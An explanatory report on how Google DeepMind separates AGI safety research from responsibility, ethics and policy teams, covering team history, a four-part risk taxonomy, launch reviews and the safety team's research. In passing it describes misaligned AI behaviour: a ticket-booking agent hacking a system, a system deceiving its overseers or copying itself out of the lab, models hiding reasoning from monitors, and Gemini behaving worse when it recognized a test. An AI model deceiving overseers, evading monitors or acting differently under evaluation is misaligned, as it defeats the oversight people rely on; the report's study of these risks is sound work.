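# How Google DeepMind separates AGI safety research from responsibility and ethics work

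## The laboratory, its teams and the kinds of risk they divide

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds the Gemini models, which power the company's chatbot and parts of its search engine, and does scientific research, for instance on protein structure. Its staff who work on the dangers of AI belong to separate teams. Some do technical research, which the laboratory calls AGI safety, on how to keep very capable future systems from causing severe harm. Others review, test and study AI for the harm it may do to users and society, work that Google usually calls responsibility. Each side has had its own council. The separation widened in September 2026, when Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of the laboratory and into the division that handles its lobbying.

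### From two laboratories to one

DeepMind began in 2010 as a British start-up that wanted to build general AI, meaning systems that can learn many kinds of task instead of one. Its co-founder Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people at the time thought of this as science fiction. The company made its name with programs that learned to play games. Google DeepMind counts DQN and AlphaGo among its early successes. DQN learned 49 Atari games from only the screen pixels and an instruction to maximize the score, and AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, followed in 2020.

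Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news agency story from the day of the announcement, cites reports of between $400 million and $500 million. For the next nine years the laboratory operated somewhat apart from the rest of the company. It was a separate unit of Alphabet, Google's parent, which until 2023 reported DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", a category for ventures with less immediate impact on the business. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as working on concepts that might have no direct use in Google's products.

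Google Brain had the opposite reputation. It started in 2011 at X, Google's lab for long-shot projects, to find out what modern AI could do for Google's products, and later joined the Google Research division. Its researchers wrote TensorFlow, a widely used software library for machine learning, and in 2017 they invented the Transformer, the network design used in almost all of today's large language models.

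On April 20, 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis said the main reason was that one team with all of Google's computing power behind it would make faster progress. Hassabis added in a note to staff that he wanted simpler decision-making. Google was competing with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had caught it unprepared, and Alba and Love reported that some Google employees believed the company was already compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

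The merger left Google's own responsible AI researchers, who study harms such as bias, outside the new laboratory. They stayed in Google Research, which also kept work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health and climate. These teams now reported to James Manyika, who already ran Google's Technology and Society teams. The responsible AI researchers joined the laboratory a year later, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving them closer to the people who build the models. Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the management, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

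### What Google means by its terms

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory's safety researchers plan for a more capable system, one that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030.

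AGI safety is technical research meant to prevent severe harm from very capable systems. Shah and colleagues call a harm severe if it is large enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society, but they count the permanent destruction of humanity as severe and exclude a fatal self-driving car crash, because fatal crashes happen regularly with human drivers. A typical AGI safety task is to build tests of whether a model could get around the people and programs that monitor it.

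The largest part of AGI safety is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers intend. Dragan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. It does what the user asked, but in a way the user would never have chosen. One alignment task is to develop ways of judging answers that are too difficult for a person to check alone. In a method called debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy slips in an error that the judge would have missed, the other has a reason to expose it, and the developers can then train the model on the judge's better-informed verdict.

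Responsibility is the broadest of these terms. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's responsible AI work, uses it to cover research, written policies, testing, launch review and monitoring after release. The research includes work on AGI risk, so in this sense AGI safety is part of responsibility. The term is narrower when it describes the work of particular teams, which review, test and study Google's AI for harm to users and society. The team that moved in 2026 studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. That article relays a Wall Street Journal story based on an internal email and message board discussions.

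AI ethics is the study of which uses and effects of AI are wrong or unfair, and to whom. One task is to work out the ethical implications of AI assistants, the subject of a paper that Google DeepMind (2024) listed in a set of slides on ethics and governance. The same short list includes the Frontier Safety Framework, which the laboratory's AGI safety researchers produced as a procedure for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory often presents the two kinds of work side by side in public.

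"Policy" has two meanings at Google. A content policy is a rule about what a product may produce or what customers may do with it, such as the rule on medical information. Public policy is the company's dealings with governments, such as negotiating the agreement that gives the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to Google's models. "Policy staff" here means the people who do public policy.

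Trust and Safety is Google's central organization for product policy, abuse prevention and pre-launch testing. Its work includes red teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users and try to get forbidden material out of a product. Google says its Content Adversarial Red Team alone ran more than 350 such exercises in 2025.

### Four sources of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI can cause harm by asking who, if anyone, means harm. Different answers call for different defenses. They arrive at four areas:

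- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, as when it gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
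- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it, as when AI gradually takes over political and economic decisions until people have lost control of them.

Dragan and colleagues present the same scheme to a general audience, using "accidents" where the longer paper uses "mistakes". The risk areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

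The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They call a harm misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if the system could not put the cause into words. If the cause lies in the outside world, they call it a mistake. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user at a funeral by a system that doesn't know about the funeral.

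This definition covers one of the oldest subjects in AI ethics. The first case of misalignment that Shah and colleagues describe is a program that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. The four sources of risk therefore do not show which team handles which problems, and Shah and colleagues say that the scheme applies to harm from AI in general.

Severity comes closer to the actual dividing line, though it does not divide the teams cleanly either. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for harm and tightening the safeguards once it appears. Severe harm rules that out because waiting for the first case would be unacceptable, so researchers have to prepare with little evidence. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harm for this reason, while granting that other risks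 matter too. Dragan and colleagues write that AGI safety "complements" the laboratory's work on harmful content, bias and transparency. But the responsibility team that moved in 2026 also tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, which are severe by any definition.

Among the sources of severe harm, Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave mistakes and structural risks out of scope. They argue that ordinary safety engineering should keep mistakes from growing into catastrophes, and that the most likely exceptions are military uses and the invention of dangerous technologies. They think structural risks are too varied for a single technical remedy and too dependent on new norms and institutions for a developer to solve.

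### Four grades of authority

Bodies that review AI projects can differ greatly in how much power they have, and company descriptions often obscure these differences. In a hypothetical case, a team has built a voice companion for people who live alone and wants to release it on June 1. A review panel fears that some users will become dependent on it and wants a six-month trial first.

If the panel can only give advice, the team can choose whether to ask for its opinion and can release the companion on June 1 whatever the panel thinks. Under mandatory review, the team must submit the project and wait for the panel's findings, but it can then go ahead without changing anything. The panel gains information and perhaps some time, and it may create a written record that is awkward for the team, but the team still makes the decision.

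If the panel has the power of approval, the companion cannot be released until the panel agrees. Whether this power is decisive depends on who sits on the panel and who has authority over it. If the executive in charge of the companion chairs the panel, or can take a refusal to a superior who grants the approval instead, the people who want the launch can still get it. A veto is the power to stop a project against the wishes of those who run it, so if the panel has a veto and uses it, the companion stays in the laboratory on June 1 even if the team, its head and the head's superior all want it released.

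Google's own wording covers the first three grades. Its 2026 report says the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, offers "perspectives and recommendations", which is advice. Google also writes that its AI launches undergo expert reviews, which amounts to at least mandatory review. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but Google does not name the forum's members in that description or explain whether an executive can overrule them, so outsiders cannot tell whether its approval amounts to a veto. Dragan and colleagues use milder verbs for the two councils attached to the two sides, writing that the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council evaluate, advise and recommend.

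### Where the teams sat

Before the merger, Google did responsibility work in at least three places. DeepMind set up its own ethics research group in 2017, IBTimes UK reported. Google Research had the responsible AI teams, which Google centralized in February 2021 (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). The Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for developing and using AI. This team belonged to the compliance office inside Global Affairs, the division for lobbying and public policy, according to a January 2024 WIRED story quoted by OODA Loop. Around the same time, about 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, which Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* also places within Global Affairs. So Global Affairs had housed reviewers of AI projects for years before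 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported the transfer of the 90-person team.

The AGI safety researchers moved much less. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes their team as the laboratory's main one for technical work on existential risk, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still does. The team appears to have stayed in the laboratory after September 2026, but this is inferred from reports that research teams would stay there. The position of the policy staff is the least certain. Apart from the lobbyists in Global Affairs, the laboratory had its own governance and public engagement teams, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still listed in March 2026. It is unclear whether the reorganization affected them.

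| | Before April 2023 | After April 2024 | After September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety teams | DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind (inferred) |
| Responsibility teams | Google Research; Global Affairs; DeepMind's own ethics researchers | Google DeepMind; Trust and Safety, within Global Affairs | Global Affairs, including Trust and Safety (the latter inferred) |
| Policy staff | Global Affairs (inferred) | Global Affairs; governance staff in Google DeepMind | Global Affairs; place of the laboratory's governance staff unclear |

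## What the AGI safety and alignment teams do

DeepMind has had a team for AGI safety since 2016, two years after Google bought the company. Rohin Shah, who runs the team's current successor, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that DeepMind "didn't need to have it" but paid for it anyway. Two teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, later took over the work. "Scalable" refers to ways of supervising AI that should keep working once a system is more capable than its supervisors.

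### The February 2024 organization

In February 2024 Google DeepMind grouped its safety researchers into an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization*, which is based on a TechCrunch report, it combined existing teams with a new one for AGI safety. It also gave Google a counterpart to Superalignment, OpenAI's group for controlling systems far more capable than people. WinBuzzer lists Scalable Alignment, based in London, as separate from the new team. But the AGI safety team later counted both Alignment and Scalable Alignment as its predecessors, so the new team was probably made up largely of people who already worked at DeepMind.

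Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley, headed the organization. She had come to alignment through robotics and had worked on safety at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, she told other researchers that she had taken leave to work in industry because AI was becoming more capable, and that her new job covered problems from the near term onward. According to WinBuzzer, the near-term problems included models that give misleading medical advice or amplify bias and injustice.

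Besides the AGI safety researchers, Dragan's organization had two units whose work related to such problems. Shah and colleagues, in their 2024 summary of the AGI safety team's work, list Gemini Safety, which did safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which developed alignment methods for people with differing values and viewpoints. Two months after the February announcement, Google's responsible AI researchers, who also studied bias, moved into Google DeepMind, which from then on had people working on bias on both sides of the division.

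The teams therefore never divided their work strictly into future and present harms. The division seems to have depended more on the kind of work. Dragan's staff changed how models behave, mostly through training, while responsibility staff reviewed projects and studied effects on users. This distinction is an inference from the teams' publications, and testing is an exception because both groups tested models.

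Within Dragan's organization, safety work on current products still differed from research on future AI. Shah said in 2024 that there was no sharp line between Gemini Safety and his own team, but that most of the work of making current products safe had little to do with misalignment. He guessed that AGI safety research would be about ten times slower if his team did only product safety work.

### Two branches, four leaders and a sponsor

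In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment team had two branches. AGI Alignment developed alignment methods for very capable systems and ways to see what goes on inside them. Frontier Safety tested whether current models had dangerous abilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework. When the team recruited in early 2025, it described the same two branches under the same leaders.

Those leaders were Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor. In large companies, an executive sponsor is usually a senior manager who backs a team and argues for it higher up without running it day to day, but the team has not explained what Legg did in the role. Legg co-founded DeepMind, is its Chief AGI Scientist and led the AGI Safety Council, so the technical researchers had a direct connection to one of the laboratory's most senior people.

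Shah and colleagues reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, about August, so it had nearly doubled since the start of 2023. Shah put its size at that point at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, which implies 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. The count left out people who worked on present-day safety, including Gemini Safety.

Researchers in AGI Alignment mostly chose their own projects, provided they could convince Shah that the work would reduce risk and could find enough collaborators. One of the branch's main projects was debate, the method in which two copies of a model criticize each other's answers before a judge. In experiments with existing models, which the researchers did not train for debating, the results were mostly disappointing:

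- When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate should in theory have worked about as well as giving the judge all the information. It did significantly worse.
- When all sides had the same information, weak judges that read a debate did no better than weak judges that answered alone.
- Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, if at all. This matters most for the method's future, since debate is supposed to help people supervise systems that keep getting stronger.

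The judges in these experiments were language models, and Shah and colleagues thought poor judging explained the results better than poor arguing did. They planned to train the judges first and then the debaters. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how trained debaters would perform before a human judge.

Debate also has a theoretical difficulty, because a debater defending a false answer can break an easy question into many hard ones, and its opponent may be unable to find the one that contains the error. In a later version, described by Shah and Farquhar, the opponent instead gives a probability for each claim. The first debater then has to identify a wrong probability, which it cannot do because it has made the claims too obscure for itself as well. In July 2026 the group still spent most of its effort on debate experiments but had not yet published the recent ones.

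Frontier Safety's best-known early project was a set of dangerous capability evaluations. Testers cannot ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitute tasks that require similar skills. In one kind of test, they give the model software tools and a task an attacker might need to do, then record how many of the intermediate steps it completes, so they can see its ability growing before it can do the whole task.

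If a model does badly on the substitute tasks, the testers conclude that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards. That conclusion holds only if they tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The team ran such tests on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2. It considered the Gemini 1.5 tests good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

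### How the 2025 paper chose its risks

The team acknowledged in 2024 that these projects did not yet add up to a plan. It published one in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper addresses two sources of risk: misuse, where the adversary is a user with bad intent, and misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system itself. To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, for instance by restricting access to vetted users. To counter misalignment, they propose training the system well and also guarding against it as a company guards against an employee it does not trust.

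Their argument for treating these two and setting aside mistakes and structural risks has six premises:

1. Some harms are so large that a developer cannot wait for the first case. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.
2. Preparing early has costs, because researchers have little evidence and may develop defenses that turn out to be useless or harmful. They should therefore prepare for dangers that foreseeable AI systems could pose and leave more speculative ones for later, such as those of superintelligence.
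3. Leaving dangers for later is acceptable because AI improves without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. They will see a danger coming while there is still time to study it.
4. Risks belong together if they have similar remedies, even when they lead to different disasters. Loss of control over AI, for example, counts as misuse if a person brings it about on purpose, as misalignment if the system does, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over their decisions.
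5. Mistakes seldom cause severe harm, because nobody is trying to get around the precautions and ordinary safety engineering can deal with them.
6. Each structural risk needs its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

If all six are true, a technical team at an AI company should focus on misuse and misalignment. Anyone who accepts that AI could cause severe harm will find the first two hard to dispute, but the other four are more open to objection.

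The premise about mistakes relies on experience with human error. Shah and colleagues note that mistakes become more harmful as AI agents act more in the world. They also warn that a system that splits a large task into many small ones may lack information about how the partial solutions were produced, and may misuse them as a result. They compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. One remedy they propose is to keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, but they concede that competition could lead to military deployment despite the risk. Governments and company executives decide whether to apply the remedy there, and safety researchers have little say. The premise is more convincing for most commercial products.

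Shah and colleagues reason differently about structural risks. They argue that these risks lack a common technical remedy and that a developer cannot do much about them, but do not claim that they are less serious than misuse or misalignment. But a problem that needs its own remedy can still have a technical part. Two of the paper's examples are AI companions that draw people away from real relationships and a single AI assistant whose moral advice everyone follows. A developer could measure how often its model encourages dependence, or how far it pushes different users toward the same moral view, and could train it to do less of either. Shah and colleagues accept a weaker version of this point, since they expect better alignment methods to help society carry out its chosen solutions. They also leave open whether their examples are severe enough to fall within the paper's scope.

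Reducing one of the two risks that the paper does treat may increase the other, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned AGI would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A system that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to someone who tells it to do harm. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, but consider good governance essential in the meantime.

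Shah and colleagues can partly answer this objection because their defenses against misuse do not depend on the system obeying its user. The system can refuse a request, and a separate program can watch for attempts at misuse. However, these defenses work only at companies that install them, and Shah and colleagues concede that an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model. They compare governance with the technical work and call it "equally if not more important." The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for their choice of technical problems, but it shows how much they leave to others.

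The premise that AI improves without large jumps has a similar weakness. It concerns improvement relative to computing power and research effort, and Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will one day do much of the research itself. Progress could then be smooth by their measure and still leave people little time to react. They propose using AI to speed up safety research too. In the interview with Wiblin, Shah said he expects this to work for technical safety, since it resembles the research that makes AI more capable. He was less hopeful about governance, which requires other skills and whose practitioners may not want to hand their work to AI. If he is right, solutions to structural risks are the most likely to come too late, because his team leaves those risks mainly to governance.

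### The team in late 2026

By July 2026 the team had moved much closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar described AI development as "fully in the midgame" and said they now focused more on getting safety measures into production. Shah had told Wiblin that this was difficult because Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, command of many languages and safety, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. He said his team knew what it wanted to do and increasingly needed software engineers who could implement it.

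A new area called Deep Alignment shows the change most clearly. The team used to avoid Gemini's current safety problems because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future systems. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models probably resemble the future systems that will speed up AI research, so lessons from today's models have a good chance of carrying over. Deep Alignment researchers look for projects with lasting value and work with the Gemini teams to build the results into the model. One of their studies examined which parts of Gemini's training give the model its safety properties. Such work is harder to distinguish from product safety, because the remaining difference is mainly in why the researchers chose the project.

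Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, also moved toward practical use. In 2024 the team put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into patterns that people can recognize. Results on practical tasks were mostly negative, and the researchers turned to other methods, including probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of something specific, such as attempted misuse. Gemini's safeguards against misuse now include probes, which the team helped to add.

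Much of the team's other work concerns monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and other researchers had often dismissed this text as an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. Shah and Farquhar argue that it is unreliable mainly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing out its reasoning. On hard tasks the model needs the written steps to succeed, so a harmful plan that takes difficult reasoning should leave traces in the text. In the team's experiments, models that needed to reason in writing struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The argument would no longer apply if developers switched to models that reason without words. Shah's median guess in December 2025 was that readable reasoning would last another four to five years. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into AI agents that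 the company uses internally.

The team also tests whether models would sabotage their users' work, using situations taken from actual deployment. Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized a test, apparently because it took the test to be about strategic skill. Shah and Farquhar hope that such tests will catch early cases of a model working against its developers, but doubt that they would catch a very skilled model.

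Frontier Safety work has spread beyond the AGI safety team, and the two-branch structure from 2024 is out of date. That year, the AGI safety researchers did much of the work under the Frontier Safety Framework. Now, according to Shah and Farquhar, it involves a "huge number of teams across Google", and partner teams developed the tests for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. An undated entry on *Google Deepmind* in an outside survey of AI safety research lists separate groups for risk assessment, safeguards and loss of control.

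Shah still leads the team, but its place in the company is less clear. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced new management, with Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app, reporting to Pichai. Neither of their messages mentions the safety teams, Dragan or Legg. The AGI safety researchers presumably report to Kavukcuoglu indirectly, but it is unclear whether Dragan's wider organization still exists in its 2024 form or whether Legg is still the sponsor. Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on AGI strategy.

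There is also no recent figure for the team's size. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind had some safety openings but was hiring less for safety than Anthropic or OpenAI. In mid-2026 the team was recruiting for several roles. The 2024 estimate of 30 to 50 people is well below the roughly 90 that DIGITIMES reported for the responsibility team, but the two figures are two years apart, and the 2024 estimate excludes everyone who worked on the safety of current models.

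## What the responsibility, ethics and policy teams do

Responsibility work at Google began in separate groups. DeepMind and Google Research each had ethics researchers, who studied the harm AI could do. Google also had reviewers, who examined other employees' projects before launch. Between 2021 and 2024 the company merged, moved and split these groups, until most of the work was done in either Google DeepMind or Trust and Safety.

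### Ethics research at DeepMind

DeepMind launched its ethics unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Its two heads were Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), the unit started with eight people and hoped to triple in size within a year. DeepMind was facing criticism at the time for improper use of health data.

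Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave the unit two aims: to help engineers apply ethical ideas in their daily work, and to help the public foresee and shape AI's effects on society. The unit would conduct and fund research with scholars from the humanities and social sciences, and a group of independent Fellows would advise it. The studies they admired included Julia Angwin's work on racism in criminal justice algorithms that were already in use. They did not mention any power for the unit to review DeepMind's own projects. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the unit was separate from the AI ethics board Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. The members of that board were still secret.

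Ethicists took part in an internal review committee with machine learning researchers, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, described the committee in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). It discussed how to spread the benefits of a technology, whether to change a research area and which projects needed outside advice.

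Ibrahim's main example of outside advice was AlphaFold. DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts, in fields from biosecurity to human rights, on how to release the program's predictions. It had considered leaving out the low-confidence predictions, but the experts recommended keeping them. DeepMind agreed, and biologists now treat low confidence as a good indicator that a protein has no fixed shape. Because the advice made the release larger and more useful, the example is weak evidence of how DeepMind would have treated advice to delay or cancel something.

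Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, is the laboratory's best-known ethicist and was the lead author of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2024. The paper considers the assistant, its user, its developer and society when assessing whether an assistant is aligned. By this standard, an assistant is misaligned if it helps its user deceive other people, or if it keeps a lonely user talking because the developer profits from it. The AGI safety researchers' usual definition mentions only the developer's intentions, so the assistant with the lonely user could count as aligned if its developer wanted long conversations.

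In the same month, Google published a persuasion study on how to reduce the risk that generative AI will exploit people's cognitive biases or misrepresent information to them.

This kind of research can influence products through Google's assessments of its models. According to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), staff draw on in-house ethics and safety research when they list a model's possible benefits and harms. For instance, a 2023 paper that classified the social harms of algorithms informed the company's risk assessments before launch. Ethicists can thus add to the list of harms that reviewers look for, but the people who run the review and the product decide what to do when reviewers find one.

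Some of the laboratory's philosophers also work on future systems. Henry Shevlin, who joined in 2026 and also works at a Cambridge research center, studies machine minds and relationships between people and AI. His professional profile lists contributions to "AGI readiness" and to a program on human flourishing (Shevlin, 2026). His interests include whether a machine could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. The AGI safety researchers prepare for the same systems but mainly study how to control them.

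The policy staff's work overlaps with ethics research, as Harding's career and the membership of the 2023 committee suggest. It also produces commitments that product teams must keep. In 2024, for example, Google signed an industry accord against deceptive uses of AI in elections and a set of child safety principles for generative AI.

### The Ethical AI team at Google Research

Google Research had its own group, the Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Its members studied bias in AI systems and ways to make developers more open about what they had built. One of their most successful ideas was the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs in tests, including for different groups of people. Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed it in a 2019 paper. Google compares it to a nutrition label and notes that other companies adopted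 it too.

Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute with her managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, but the company said she had resigned. Mitchell's employment ended two months later. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes both women as fired, whereas Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) mentions only that "a prominent researcher left". After Gebru's departure, Google changed how it reviews research papers to make the process more consistent and transparent. It also appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff retention team.

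In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass described the change as an attempt to stabilize the groups. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom members of the Ethical AI team had come to see as an important ally, still resigned in April, and BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that other researchers were interviewing for jobs elsewhere. Ali Alkhatib, a data ethics researcher at the University of San Francisco, accused Google of sabotaging its own efforts to become a credible center of research. A Google spokesman replied that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the past year. That did not address Alkhatib's concern about credibility, because the number of papers a company publishes does not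 show whether its researchers can publish findings that it dislikes.

By the end of 2021, Google had combined dozens of research and technical teams into Croak's organization, Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology, which was growing to 200 people.

Google's work on skin tone shows how such research could get into products. To check whether a camera or an image search works equally well for everyone, engineers need a way to classify skin tones. Most used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed in 1975 to assess sensitivity to ultraviolet light. It has only six tones and covers light skin better than dark skin. Google's researchers worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who had developed a ten-tone scale. In a US study, participants found Monk's scale more inclusive than Fitzpatrick's and as representative of their own skin as a cosmetics company's palette of 40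 shades. People labeling photographs would have found it hard to apply 40 shades consistently. By the end of 2022, Google was using Monk's scale in its Pixel 7 phone, Google Photos and image search, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

### How Responsible Innovation reviewed a project

Google founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, when it published the AI Principles. The original Principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The team had about half a dozen full-time members at first and drew on specialists from other parts of the company.

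The Responsible Innovation team was the middle level of a three-level system. Below it, product teams had their own experts in privacy, user experience and safety. Responsible Innovation reviewed projects from across the company, while special committees handled areas such as health and cloud computing. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives.

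A team that wanted a review applied through an internal website. The reviewers had backgrounds in fields such as ethics, law, human rights and engineering. By 2022 they worked roughly as follows:

1. They identified possible harms with the help of a classification that social scientists, engineers and others had built from published research and hundreds of earlier cases.
2. They estimated each risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood and frequency. They began with the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards.
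3. They weighed the risks against the benefits and counted the harm of not launching. Withholding a tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease, for instance, also has a cost.
4. They matched the risks to safeguards and advised the team on its launch. They could approve the project, approve it with recommendations or ask for a more thorough rework.

The second step, which multiplies a harm's size by its likelihood, suits harms that reviewers can observe and count. For example, a harm of size 100 that occurs once in 1,000 uses gets a score of 0.1, and so does a harm of size 1 that occurs once in ten uses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, reviewers would have to guess the likelihood, and the score would depend almost entirely on that guess. The AGI safety researchers face this problem with most of the risks they study.

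Reviewers approved most projects on condition that the team followed their suggestions. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, two especially common conditions were testing for fairness with people from a variety of backgrounds and publishing a model card or, for a dataset, a similar document called a data card. The idea for model cards came from the Ethical AI team.

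Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and some had larger consequences. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reported that the reviews led to a change in research on visual speech recognition, or lip reading. Kent Walker, the head of Global Affairs, provided the figures, so his division was already speaking publicly about the reviews in 2018.

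The most detailed public example is Imagen, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that pictures of people could be used as deepfakes or pornography, or could spread stereotypes, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the program were disappointed because competing programs had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces to test whether an existing face detector could pick out the photorealistic ones. The detector worked well, and Google began to allow people in the images as long as their faces did not look like photographs.

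This reduced the risk of deepfakes but did not remove the stereotypes. Imagen tended to make people light-skinned and to match professions to Western gender roles. In 2022, Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards. The following year, Google weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the value of cheap images for small businesses, and chose to make image generation available with strict testing and filters. The review had delayed and changed the technology, though Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) does not explain how much of the stereotyping remained by then.

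The Principles ruled out surveillance only if it violated accepted norms, so reviewers needed a separate method for assessing it, which they tested in 2022. They asked what a system was for and who would use it, then considered safeguards such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. They used this method on Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images, and concluded that the dataset's value for environmental research outweighed the potential for harm.

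Reviewers spent more and more of their time on language models. In 2021, the year after the dispute over Gebru's paper, the Advanced Technology Review Council ruled that research on large language models could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch a model without a full review. LaMDA, an early conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews by late 2022. One concern was that users would attribute human qualities to it, and the same concern arose with Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. After testing when people might mistake Bard for a human, Google limited its use of personal pronouns and stopped it from claiming to be human.

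In 2023 the number of reviews more than doubled, to over 500. Most of them covered plans to put generative AI models into products. Google did not break the total down by outcome, so it is unclear how often the reviewers changed or rejected a project.

### Two moves in 2024

Most of the Responsible Innovation team moved to Trust and Safety in January 2024, which WIRED reported under the headline "Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog".

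Google had already begun to make the reviews part of Enterprise Risk Management, the system it uses to track risks of every kind, according to its report for 2023. A single process would compare early product designs with existing and expected laws, technical standards and the AI Principles. Google expected this to help it comply with the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order on AI.

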